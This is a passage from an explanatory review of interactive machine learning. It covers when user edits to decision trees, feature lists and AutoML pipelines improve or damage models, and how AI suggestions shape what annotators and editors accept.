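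The house-price result suggests that memory was not the read-only group's only difficulty. With the tree on the screen, these participants predicted the AI's output correctly in 61.9% of cases. Following the tree's branches should have given about 97%, since house-price trees agreed with their networks that often. Many participants must have misread the tree or answered from their own idea of house prices. One complained that a branch led from more bedrooms to a low price, when logically the price should have been high. The group's low score may therefore reflect disbelief as much as poor understanding. Co-editors could remove a branch that made no sense to them, so they had less reason to disbelieve the tree.

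### Writing a rule or labelling 148 cases

People usually teach a model something new by giving it labelled examples. Chen and colleagues estimated how many it would take to match co-editing on the heart-disease task. They took the AI trained on the original data and trained it further on a growing number of guideline cases. It reached the co-editing group's average result when 148 of the 460 cases had labels. At an assumed 6.6 seconds per label, labelling them would take a person 16.28 minutes, while co-editors spent an average of 3.36 minutes editing.

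The guideline tree, not a person, generated the labels in this comparison, so the program had to reconstruct from examples a rule that the co-editors had in front of them. Unsurprisingly, writing down a known rule takes less time than conveying it through 148 cases. The advantage would probably shrink for someone who has to work the rule out first, and it could disappear for a doctor who recognises patients at risk but can't express the signs as thresholds. The simulation also assumes that people would label every case exactly as the guideline tree does, which favours labelling.

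### Reasons for accepting and resisting

In interviews, the co-editors gave different reasons for accepting suggestions. C21, a pharmacy student, accepted a suggested threshold for maximum heart rate because they were unfamiliar with the normal range. C23 accepted changes that were close to the original values. C24 let CoExplain rearrange an entire tree, expecting it to produce something better than their own simple tree. C15 wanted the house-price tree to include age, but after several suggestions left it out, they decided to follow the AI and see what happened.

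C23 at least compared the new values with values chosen beforehand. C21 and C24 accepted the suggestions because they did not expect to do better themselves. This is reasonable if the suggestions are good, but it offers no protection when they are bad, and even C21, who had relevant training, did it. Small changes are also easy to accept because little seems to depend on them, but even a slight shift in a threshold can affect many people.

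Some participants changed their minds about the subject. C21 at first wondered why the AI gave so little weight to age, and later concluded that age was not a strong factor. That conclusion may be correct for the records the suggestions were based on, but C21 could not check whether it also held for the population the guideline rule was based on.

Participants resisted suggestions mainly when they felt they knew the subject. One wanted bathrooms and bedrooms in the house-price tree, and another, C19, who was familiar with real estate, found a suggested tree "way too simple". C25 rejected the reasoning behind a large shift in the cholesterol threshold and was confused when a suggestion swapped the positions of age and cholesterol. C26 described a general policy of trusting one's own judgement in familiar areas such as house prices.

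People who are familiar with a subject can still misjudge whether a suggestion is wrong. For example, a question about bedrooms can be removed from a decision tree with little loss of accuracy if living area already provides most of the same information, but a homeowner may still find the result absurd. The interviews also give no counts, so they can't show which of these reasons led to most of the acceptances.

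All of these participants had written a tree before they saw a suggestion. Chen and colleagues chose this order and note that rules written first by the AI might bias users towards its version. The 89.74% figure therefore covers revisions to people's own work, not acceptance of a complete tree shown to them at the start.

### Labels that arrive before the user has decided

Research on data labelling comes closer to that situation. In many labelling projects, a model proposes labels and people review them, often before forming their own view. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared the labels people chose after seeing suggestions with those chosen by people who saw none. They recruited 410 annotators to label excerpts from group conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, which annotators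 labelled by theme from a list of 20. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

When annotators worked without suggestions, their majority decisions included 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When they could see GPT-4's labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented the labels. All five annotators chose the same label as GPT-4 in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second language model.

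The overlap of 81% to 87% overstates how much the suggestions influenced people. The unassisted group shows that people would have chosen 40% of the labels anyway, so showing the suggestions accounts for somewhat more than half of the overlap. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparable baseline for CoExplain, which would be the share of its edits that participants would have made unprompted.

The annotators appeared to read before answering. They got about 12% of simple comprehension checks wrong, and suggestions did not change this significantly. People with suggestions spent between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those without, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their work. Attentive people can apparently adopt a plausible answer without noticing how much it has influenced them.

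Accepted labels can also distort evaluations of the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Annotators without suggestions found four excerpts in which people based vaccination decisions on data, while those with suggestions found 19. Because the labels call for interpretation, neither count is clearly correct. But anyone who uses accepted suggestions as held-out data is partly testing the model against its own labels.

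*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that annotates speaker attributes, avoids some of this influence by showing annotators the model's labels only after they have judged a text themselves. An expert reviewed a set of texts chosen because labels disagreed. For eight of nine labels, more than 90% of the original human annotations were right, but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases to which a label applied. The selection of disputed texts probably exaggerates these omissions. Even so, the result suggests that a late suggestion can remind annotators of labels they missed. Their first judgement also remains on record for comparison.

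The effort needed to correct a suggestion also affects whether people accept it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Unlike conversation themes, these figures are either right or wrong. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to enter the right one. The extra step led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

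All eight versions of the task included suggestions, so Beck and colleagues cannot show how people would have done without them. Their result is still relevant to interfaces such as CoExplain's, where users can accept a whole tree in one action but need several to keep only the good parts. Some users may accept the whole tree because it takes less effort. If so, the acceptance rate depends partly on the interface, and the same people might accept fewer of the same trees whole if it were easier to accept single edits.

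Two recent studies of writing with AI help to interpret acceptance rates, although writing has no held-out accuracy and usually no correct answer. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people about short essays they had written with automatic suggestions. Many treated suggested text as a template they could change later, which appeared to make them more willing to accept it. In a related set of 1,291 writing sessions, people with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, followed 14 teams for a week. Users accepted AI suggestions 136 times when these answered a user's comment, but only 16 times when they came from a task that the AI carried out across the document, even though such tasks produced 376 of the 468 comments in the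 logs. Users had asked for both kinds, since they wrote the tasks themselves and 60 of the 67 tasks ran only when someone started them. Lehmann and colleagues explain that a reply to a comment concerned the passage the user was already working on, while a task could leave many comments anywhere in the document, and users who felt overwhelmed ignored some of them. CoExplain's suggestions were editable and concerned the one small tree the user was working on, so both studies give some reason to expect a high acceptance rate. The rate might be lower for a program that scattered many proposals over a larger model.

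## When user edits improve a model and when they damage it

Users can rarely check every prediction an edit changes, so they need another reason to expect an improvement. The best reason is that they know something about the target distribution that is missing from the training data. The edit must also encode that knowledge in the model.

Suppose two users each lower the hours threshold in the income tree from 40 to 36, so their edits look identical in a log. The first user knows that a full-time week is 36 hours in the region where the tree will be used, while all the training records come from places where it is 40. Her edit adds information that the program could not have learned from those records. The second user has just come across a well-educated person in the training data who works 38 hours and earns a lot. The program had already used that record, along with all the others, to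 set the threshold at 40, so his edit adds no information and gives one person too much influence.

### Judging one word at a time

The user who reacted to a single record made a local decision, which Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) define in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* as one made without considering all the available information. They suspected that fast interactive tools encourage such decisions, and tested this on programs that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. The programs' features are words and short phrases, and the user decides which ones the program may use.

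A word is hard to judge in isolation. Qu, Arguello and Wang note in a case study of unintuitive features that "problems" is a sign of a positive product review. Satisfied customers may often write that they had no problems, but a user who sees only the word would expect a negative review. A word's value also depends on the model's other features. Removing "worst" may make little difference if the model still has "the worst" and "worst film".

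Wu and colleagues first asked 100 crowdworkers whether each of 56 words would help a program judge film reviews. Each word came with ten short excerpts and two scores, supposedly for a model with the word and a model without it. The researchers had invented the scores so that they could make them conflict with the word's meaning. For "amazing", the screen showed 52 with the word and 94 without it. Both meaning and scores influenced the answers, but the word's emotional strength had about three times as much weight as the scores. People also took longer to answer when the two conflicted.

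In the next experiment, 25 people with some training in machine learning did the same task with a real model. Each participant's program learned from 400 film reviews and started with about 6,460 words and phrases. The participant judged the 56 that the program ranked as most informative. For each one, the program trained one model with it and one without it, then showed both models' F1 scores on another 100 reviews. If the participant called it irrelevant, the program removed it before moving on to the next.

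The average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews that participants never saw. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, since the same 100 reviews guided all 56 decisions.

The drop of 0.011 could be due to chance, since Wu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval that includes zero and a p-value of 0.230. Their later statement that practitioners "degraded" the model is stronger than this test supports. However, their figures are not quite consistent. They also report a standard deviation of 0.019 across the 25 participants, which implies an interval that excludes zero (about −0.019 to −0.003). The safe conclusion is that the edits brought no gain and may have done slight harm.

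The displayed scores were a poor guide. On average, removing a single word appeared to change F1 by more than 0.04, or roughly four reviews in 100. One word among 6,460 can hardly matter that much. Some of the difference probably came from retraining, because the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees built partly at random.

Participants paid little attention to the scores. They removed 28.3 words on average, and for 14.2 of these the model without the word had the higher score. If they had ignored the scores completely, the expected number would have been about 13. In a questionnaire, they rated the importance of the scores at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the words. A slight tendency to follow a noisy score, repeated over 56 words, may still have inflated it.

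### Simulated users

Wu and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated users and ran 97,200 simulations. These covered film reviews, tweets and spam email, three learning algorithms, and several ways of deleting or replacing features. Some simulated users considered only the emotional strength of a word, some only the score, and some weighed the two as the 25 practitioners had. Each continued until it had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so users tiring and stopping early can't explain the results. None of the three ways of deciding produced a reliable change in the average test score.

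The amount of data did make a difference. The record counts in this table include the records the program used for training and those it used for feedback.

| Records | Average effect of edits on test F1 | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Improvement | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | No reliable change | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | Deterioration | 0.009 |

With few records, chance patterns are common, and a user with even a rough idea of which words matter can remove some of them. With more records, the data already contain most of what such a user knows. The number of records also affected the final score more than the edits did, so Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time.

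Weak models were the easiest to improve. In a pilot with only five training examples, edits helped on average, but the edited models were still only about as good as guessing. The same happened when the researchers forced the models to be extremely simple. Reporting only the improvement could make either case look like a success.

The many simulation runs are weaker evidence about people than they appear, because the simulated users knew nothing about the subject except a dictionary's score for the emotional strength of each word. The dictionary treats "Oscar" as neutral, although the word is often praise in a film review. Emotional strength is even less relevant to recognising spam, which may be one reason the edits made spam detection worse on average.

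### Counting the same data twice

Users can also mislead a program even when they have real knowledge and use it sensibly. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) describe how this happens in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. The program shows the user its estimate, and the user takes it into account when giving feedback. The program then treats that feedback as independent evidence, so it counts the training data twice.

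Suppose a program and a user are estimating how strongly a word affects a rating. The data suggest 2, while the user's own belief is 0. Each estimate has a variance of 1, which measures its uncertainty. To combine two independent estimates, one weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

mean = (1 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (1 + 1) = 1

variance = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

Now suppose the user sees the program's estimate, combines it correctly with her own belief, and reports 1 with a variance of 1/2. Her report has a precision of 2. If the program adds the data again, it gets:

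mean = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (2 + 1) = 4/3

variance = 1 / (2 + 1) = 1/3

The new estimate is too close to the data and too certain. The program would reach the same answer from two separate datasets that both gave an estimate of 2. In general, counting the data *m* times and the user's belief once gives a mean of 2*m*/(*m* + 1) and a variance of 1/(*m* + 1). With *m* = 9, the mean is 1.8 and the variance is 0.1, so the user's belief has very little effect on the estimate, and the program is much more certain.

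A program that records what it displayed can undo the error. The user's report has a precision of 2, and subtracting the data's precision of 1 leaves 1. The corresponding mean is (2 × 1 − 1 × 2) / 1 = 0, which is what the user believed before she saw the estimate.

Daee and colleagues apply this idea to probabilities. Their program estimates the probability that a word is relevant to a product's star rating, and the user gives her own probability after seeing the estimate. Dividing the odds she reports by the program's odds gives her own contribution. For "best", the program estimated 0.89 and participants answered 0.90 on average, which raises the odds only from about 8 to 9. The same contribution would raise an even chance to just 0.53. A program that treated the 0.90 as new evidence and combined it with its own 0.89 would arrive at 0.99. For "recommend", the program estimated 0.16 and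 participants answered 0.74 on average, a contribution large enough to raise an even chance to 0.94.

Daee and colleagues recruited 48 students and researchers for the experiment, then excluded three who had left most questions unanswered or finished implausibly fast. The remaining 45 judged 70 keywords from reviews of kitchen products by moving a slider between 0 and 1. For 23 people, every slider started at 0. For the other 22, it started at the program's estimate, and all of them knew how the starting position had been set. The program had learned from 500 reviews, and the team tested it on another 4,649.

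| Feedback used by the program | Average squared error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who did not see the program's estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who saw the estimates, used as given | 1.744 |
| From people who saw the estimates, corrected for double counting | 1.705 |

Feedback reduced the error in both groups, so these users knew something useful. The answers of those who saw the estimates correlated more strongly with them, at 0.46 on average compared with 0.33 in the other group. Some correlation is normal even without influence, because users' answers and the data both reflect how customers write. Correcting for double counting reduced the error further for each of the 22 participants.

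This is good evidence that displayed estimates influence feedback and that modelling the influence can help. But it doesn't show that displaying the estimates made the predictions worse, because the two groups' uncorrected errors were almost equal. Starting the sliders at 0 may also have influenced the comparison group, since zero can act as an anchor.

The corrected feedback also did better than feedback from people who had seen no estimates, so removing the double counting may not explain the whole gain. After the correction, the feedback's average correlation with the program's estimates was −0.017, far below the 0.33 found when people saw no estimates. The correction may therefore remove some of what users knew independently. It may help partly by giving more weight to the words on which users and the program disagreed.

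CoExplain could have a similar problem when it keeps a new suggestion close to the user's current tree. If the user has just accepted a suggestion, that tree already reflects the training data, but CoExplain treats it as the user's own view.

### Similar tasks, different results

The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Daee and colleagues had similar designs, but user input improved predictions in only one of them. In both, the program learned from a few hundred reviews and was tested on others from the same source, and participants needed little more than a good command of English. The most likely reason for the different results is that the two programs used participants' knowledge differently.

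In Wu and colleagues' experiment, calling a word relevant did not change the model. A participant who knew that "awful" signals a bad review couldn't tell the model to rely on it more. She could only delete words from a list that the program had compiled of those the data showed to be informative. Daee and colleagues' participants could point out words that the program had underrated. For example, the program estimated the probability that "good" was relevant at 0.26, while participants who saw this estimate answered 0.71 on average. With 824 keywords and only 500 training reviews, the program was unlikely to learn the relevance of every word by itself, and people could supply much of it from everyday experience.

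Other differences may have contributed. Daee and colleagues asked for feedback only once and displayed no performance score, so participants could not adjust their answers in response to one. Their program weighed each answer as evidence, whereas Wu and colleagues' program applied every deletion. Neither study varied these factors separately. Wu and colleagues limit their claim to selecting features for classifying text, and their results are no reason to expect every kind of edit to fail.

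### Contracts from other companies

User knowledge should be more valuable when the training data come from a different population than the data the model will be used on. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) tested people's edits in such a case. A program learned rules for finding sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Each rule was a set of conditions, such as the verb being in the past tense and appearing in a certain list. The training data were 28,174 sentences from 149 IBM procurement contracts, and the test data were 1,259 sentences from 11 contracts of other companies.

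A learned rule may include a condition that reflects only IBM's habits of wording. An engineer who knows how other companies write can drop that condition so that the rule covers more sentences. Four engineers selected and edited the learned rules in this way. Two others wrote rules from scratch in a similar interface, one with about as much experience as the four and the other with more than ten years.

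| Who or what made the model | F1 on other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| Four engineers, starting from learned rules | 0.55, 0.39, about 0.35 and 0.11 |
| Engineer with similar experience, from scratch | 0.22 |
| Engineer with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Neural network alone | 0.36 to 0.44, depending on its size |

Three of the four engineers did better than their counterpart who started from scratch, and one nearly matched the most experienced engineer. That is encouraging, but a comparison with one person can't separate the effect of the rules from that person's skill. The four averaged about 0.35 (calculated from the group average that Yang and colleagues report), slightly below the neural network's lowest score. They write that their participants beat the network by 35.58% to 43.72%, but these figures are the network's own F1 scores, so the claim appears to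 be a mistake.

The study also did not test the learned rules without edits, so it can't show whether the engineer improved them. It does suggest that learned rules can help an engineer write a better model in a short time.

The engineer who scored 0.11 had reached 0.78 on the IBM training contracts, and the interface showed her training score throughout. She said afterwards that she had worked with such categories before, but not with communication. Yang and colleagues suspect that she relied mainly on the training score. If so, she was using a score that measured performance only on IBM's contracts, and she lacked the knowledge that could have helped her judge which rules would work elsewhere.

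Users therefore need expertise in what the model is meant to predict. The practitioners in Wu and colleagues' experiment made more consistent choices than the crowdworkers, but knowing how to train a model gave them no new knowledge of film reviews. The test set matters just as much. In the CoExplain experiment, editing lowered accuracy on the AI's original data, while average accuracy on the guideline data rose. If Yang and colleagues had tested only on IBM contracts, the engineer with 0.78 might have seemed successful.

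### Trees built by hand

*Interactive machine learning* (2001) reports experiments in which users built classifiers entirely by hand, dividing the data in a simple two-dimensional display. Even people who were not experts in the subject matter often produced good models. Users did well when a few attributes were enough for accurate predictions, but learning algorithms had the advantage when many attributes interacted.

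As an extreme example, suppose three yes-or-no attributes are independent and each is "yes" half of the time, and a person has a high income when an odd number of them are "yes". A display of any two attributes shows equal numbers of high and low earners for every combination of their values, because income also depends on the third. Even a careful user couldn't find the pattern in that view. An edit to the income tree can fail for the same reason if the user considers hours and education but the right threshold also depends on age.

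The 2001 study also includes an artificial problem in which an "expert user" with domain knowledge built a much more accurate model than the learning algorithms did. Because the researchers designed the problem, this shows that outside knowledge can be decisive, but not that it often is. Experts' knowledge also helped in work with a rule editor called The Knowledge Factory. According to a summary on Webb's web page on interactive machine learning, combining that knowledge with machine learning improved accuracy and reduced development time. Users also expected the combined systems to be more accurate, which could make them less inclined to check.

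### How closely a program should follow an edit

Sometimes the user knows about something that has barely started to appear in the data. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer who wants her email program to file messages about hockey in a sports folder. The season may be over before she has enough examples to train the program, but she can already name words that such messages will contain.

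Their program, EluciDebug, shows which words led to a prediction and lets the user change the importance of each word. Kulesza and colleagues call this exchange explanatory debugging. Participants understood the program 52% better than people who used a conventional learning system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This supports editing as a fast way to teach a program something specific, but it doesn't show that the finished classifier is more accurate than any alternative. Wu and colleagues point out that EluciDebug had no separate set of data for feedback during editing. Users could therefore overfit to the test data without any sign that the model was getting worse on new messages.

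Kulesza and colleagues argue that a program should always honour the user's feedback, since people stop giving it when a program seems to disregard it. Because feedback can make predictions worse, they also want every change to be easy to reverse. Wu and colleagues instead suggest treating edits as noisy evidence that the program may partly discount. The amount of data affects how much honouring feedback conflicts with keeping predictions accurate.

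EluciDebug estimates how likely a word is in each folder from the number of times it has appeared there, plus a small constant:

probability of a word = (appearances of the word + its constant) / (appearances of all words + all constants)

The constant, usually 1, keeps a word that has not appeared yet from having a probability of zero. Suppose the program distinguishes hockey messages from baseball messages, each folder contains 1,000 words in total, and there are 500 different words. The word "stanley", from hockey's Stanley Cup, has not appeared in either folder, so its probability is 1/1,500 in both and it doesn't help the program tell the two kinds of message apart. If the user raises the word's importance for hockey and this works like nine extra appearances, its probability in hockey messages becomes 10/1,509, about ten times its probability in baseball messages.

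With 100,000 words in each folder, "stanley" might already have appeared 200 times in hockey messages and 10 times in baseball messages. The data alone make the word about 18 times more likely in hockey messages, and the same edit raises this only to 19. If the user is right, giving her edit so little weight does almost no harm, and if she is wrong, the data limit the damage. But she may think the program has ignored her edit.

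## Suggested features and complete pipelines

The user of the email program changed the importance of one word and could follow the effect. Following the effects is much harder when a program proposes hundreds of features. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed 15 new features per round for up to 50 rounds, or as many as 750 for one dataset.

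Each proposal is a formula that combines existing columns. One formula for a health dataset adds the columns for eating fruit, eating vegetables and being physically active, then divides the total by one plus the sum of smoking, heavy drinking and being unable to afford a doctor. The language model named this feature a balance of lifestyle risks. A doctor might remove the last term because being unable to afford care is not a lifestyle risk, but she would have to read several hundred formulas to find it.

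A complete pipeline is even harder to inspect because it includes every step from the raw data to the predictions, such as cleaning the data, constructing features, choosing a learning algorithm and setting its hyperparameters. An edit to an early step can change what all the later ones do. Users therefore tend to choose between finished pipelines, restrict what the program may try next, or start again. Choosing gives the program less information than editing does, because it shows which pipeline the user prefers but not why.

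### Deciding which feature to test

A program can test whether a new feature helps by adding it to the data, retraining the model and checking whether the score on the validation data rises. Li and colleagues treat this test as computationally demanding and allow only one per round. In earlier systems, the language model both proposed features and chose which to test. Li and colleagues argue that it is poor at predicting which features will help and keeps returning to unpromising ideas. They still use it to propose features, but a surrogate model chooses which to test by predicting the results without running the tests.

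Each round has up to six steps:

1. The language model reads descriptions of the columns and the results of earlier tests, then proposes 15 features.
2. The program turns each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and the columns it uses.
3. The surrogate, a neural network trained on the earlier tests, gives each proposal an estimated value μ and an uncertainty σ.
4. The program selects the proposal with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB).
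5. If the answer could matter enough, the program asks the user to compare this proposal with the runner-up.
6. The program tests one proposal and keeps the feature if the validation score rises. The untested proposals remain available for later rounds.

For a proposal *e*, the upper and lower confidence bounds are:

UCB(*e*) = μ(*e*) + √β σ(*e*)

LCB(*e*) = μ(*e*) − √β σ(*e*)

Selecting by the upper bound means that a feature with a modest estimate can be chosen over one with a better estimate if its estimate is much less certain, because the feature might turn out to be very good. The factor β sets the width of the interval. Li and colleagues choose it so that, with a probability of at least 90%, the true values of all proposals lie between their bounds. With 15 proposals, their formula makes √β about 3.5 in the first round, and it grows in later rounds.

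The 90% figure depends on the surrogate's uncertainty estimates being accurate. Their accuracy is least certain in the early rounds, when the surrogate has few tests to learn from. Li and colleagues expect the user's knowledge to be most useful in those same rounds.

### When a question is worth asking

Let *a* be the proposal with the highest upper bound and *b* the runner-up. A question can improve the round only if *b* is really better and the user's answer leads the program to switch to it. The gain is then the true value of *b* minus the true value of *a*. It is largest when *b* is as good as its upper bound and *a* as bad as its lower bound:

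expected gain from asking ≤ max(UCB(*b*) − LCB(*a*), 0)

The program prompts the user only when the two intervals overlap, meaning UCB(*b*) is above LCB(*a*), and the combined uncertainty √β(σ(*a*) + σ(*b*)) is at least as large as the penalty for interrupting the user. Li and colleagues set this penalty at 4, without giving a unit.

Suppose that, in the income example, *a* multiplies working hours by education, and *b* compares a person's hours with the usual hours in their occupation. The values below are invented and show improvement in the score, in points.

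| Situation | *a* | *b* | Bound on the gain | Combined uncertainty | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little is known about either | 2 ± 3 | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 4 − (−1) = 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| *b* is clearly worse | 2 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 1.1 − 1.5 is negative, so 0 | 1.1 | No |
| *b* may be slightly better | 2 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 | 1.1 | No |

Li and colleagues use the combined uncertainty because they take it to be at least as large as the bound on the gain. That holds only if the estimate for *a* is no lower than the estimate for *b*, which their selection rule doesn't guarantee. Suppose the estimates are 1 ± 2.8 for *a* and 2.8 ± 0.9 for *b*. The program selects *a* because its upper bound is higher, at 3.8 compared with 3.7. The combined uncertainty is only 2.8 + 0.9 = 3.7, so the program doesn't ask the user. Yet the surrogate's estimate is higher for *b*, and the possible gain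 from switching to *b* is 3.7 − (−1.8) = 5.5.

The bound is also only an upper limit. The rule checks whether an answer could matter, but it doesn't estimate how likely this user is to be right, and a user who wrongly prefers *b* makes the round worse.

The program treats the user's answer as evidence of which option is better. It assumes that users choose correctly more often when the difference is large. If *a* is better by 2 points, the assumed probability that the user prefers *a* is 98%, and if *a* is better by 0.5 points, it is 69%. The program updates the surrogate with the answer and then tests the option with the higher upper bound, which may be the one the user rejected.

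The user therefore has fairly little control over the finished model. A rejected proposal stays in the pool and can return later, and any tested feature that raises the score goes into the model even if the user dislikes it. The doctor can't remove the term about affording care from the formula, though she can prefer another formula when the program offers her the choice. Her answers mostly change the order of the tests, which matters when the rounds end before all the good proposals have been tested.

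### Thirty-one participants and forty rounds

Li and colleagues tested the method with 31 machine-learning engineers, researchers and graduate students with a background in the field. Each participant had 40 rounds to construct features for predicting whether airline passengers were satisfied. GPT-4o turned ideas into features, and a small neural network made the predictions. All participants first saw how important each original column was to a model, which was meant to give them some expertise in the task.

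Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three treatments. In the control treatment, the participant wrote an instruction in every round, and the language model turned it into features. In the second, their algorithm selected the features, but the language model decided when to ask the participant for a comparison. The third used the full method, in which the overlap and uncertainty conditions determined when to ask.

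| Outcome with the full method | Compared with participants who led | Compared with letting the language model decide when to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | Higher (p = 0.011) | No significant difference reported |
| Completion time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p = 0.02) |
| Workload | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.043) |
| Satisfaction | No significant difference reported | Slightly higher (p = 0.072) |

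Li and colleagues plot the group averages without giving their values, so the table shows which differences were statistically significant but not their size. Workload here combines participants' ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

The results are good evidence that occasionally comparing two features is quicker and less tiring than writing up to 40 instructions, but much weaker evidence that the comparisons improved the model. The control treatment differed from the full method in who came up with the features, who selected them and how much the participant had to do, and any of these could explain the difference in score. The comparison with the language model isolates the timing of the questions, and the clear benefits in that comparison were in time and workload.

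The study would have needed a group in which the algorithm ran without anyone answering questions to measure the participants' contribution. Li and colleagues made that comparison only in simulations, where GPT-4o stood in for the expert. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

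Across 13 classification datasets, the algorithm without an expert beat the best earlier method on each dataset by an average of 0.6 points when a neural network made the predictions, and by 0.8 points with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Adding the simulated expert raised scores by another 0.2 and 0.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the algorithm (all four averages are calculated from the published scores). On two datasets, the expert's answers made the XGBoost models slightly worse. How much a person would add can't be determined from these simulations, because GPT-4o's answers may reflect different knowledge from a user's.

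The user study has two further limitations. Participants' expertise came mainly from a summary of a model's behaviour on the dataset, but the program treats their answers as independent of its earlier tests. The same evidence may therefore be counted twice, a problem that Daee and colleagues corrected in their review experiment. The program also sets aside no held-out data. It tests dozens of features on the same validation data and keeps those that raise the score, so overfitting may have inflated the final scores, as it probably did with the film reviews.

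Asking the user may not save time on data of this size, either. In a timing test with 50,000 records and 100 columns, training and scoring the model took about five seconds, although Li and colleagues limited training to a single pass through the data. The airline dataset has only about 26,000 records, so testing both features could well take less time than asking someone to read and compare them. Asking makes more sense when training takes hours, or when every additional test increases the risk of overfitting and the user knows something the validation data can't show.

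### Choosing from a leaderboard

Automated machine learning (AutoML) suggests complete pipelines. A typical program tries many combinations of steps and ranks the results on a leaderboard. Early evidence of practitioners' views on these programs is mostly about their expectations. In 2019, Wang, Weisz and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists who, according to a later summary by some of the same researchers, had never used such a system. The interviewees believed that automation was the future of their work and hoped that it would support their jobs rather than undermine them. People who have never used AutoML can't report how they override or work around the pipelines it generates.

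In the later experiment, reported in *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) observed 30 professional data scientists from one multinational technology company as they built models. Half used the researchers' AutoML program, also called AutoDS, and half wrote Python in a notebook with some code already filled in. Both groups had up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could for predicting heart disease from the records of 303 patients. AutoDS produced up to eight pipelines, which users could accept unchanged or export as code and edit.

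| Measure | AutoDS | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who made an error | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Average AUROC of the submitted model | 0.919 | 0.899 (the eight without errors) |
| Time to first results | 4.3 minutes for eight pipelines | 15.0 minutes for one model |
| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

AutoDS generated models quickly, but its users still spent an average of 29 of their 30 minutes on the task, including almost ten studying the leaderboard and another four looking at the details of individual pipelines. They were less confident in the models they submitted than notebook users were in theirs, which Wang, Andres and colleagues suggest is because notebook users had put more effort into their models. However, AutoDS users' trust in such systems rose from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5 after using one, and all 15 wanted to use AutoDS in their daily work.

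The difference in errors is the most useful finding. Some notebook users forgot to separate training data from test data, or reported a score from the training data, which made their models look far better than they were. AutoDS handled this step automatically. Other notebook users reported F1 when the instructions asked for AUROC, a reporting mistake that doesn't necessarily mean the model was bad.

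The AUROC comparison is less convincing because it leaves out almost half of the notebook group. The notebook users also had to split the data themselves, so the two groups' scores probably don't come from the same patients. With 303 records in total, a difference of 0.02 could easily depend on which patients ended up in the test set.

Seven of the 15 participants submitted a pipeline other than the one with the highest score, in some cases because they had already spent time inspecting and adjusting an earlier one. Time already spent is a poor reason to prefer a model, although the top score on a small dataset may be partly luck. Seven participants also edited the generated code. Two of them raised the score, two submitted slightly worse models, and three abandoned their changes and kept the original scores. Some participants changed a setting to see whether the score responded as they expected,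 even if it went down. In a log, these edits would look like attempts to refine the model, but participants made them to check the program.

The edits split evenly between better and worse, as one would expect from people who knew how to build models but had no special knowledge of heart disease. One notebook user said he would need to talk to doctors to find out whether his model made sense. No one in the AutoDS group could consult doctors either, so the experiment can't show what a cardiologist's edits would have contributed.

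Wang, Andres and colleagues also report that participants who examined more pipelines ended up with better models. They base this on a regression that uses 11 factors to explain the scores of 15 people. A regression with that many factors for so few people can fit almost any set of scores, so the link is reasonable to test in a larger study but is not yet established.

### Pipelines written by an agent

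Some newer programs write the pipeline from scratch. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and an agent (a language model that plans steps and runs code) cleans the data, constructs features, trains a model and writes a report. The agent is not limited to a fixed set of components, and the record of its work can be long and hard to read.

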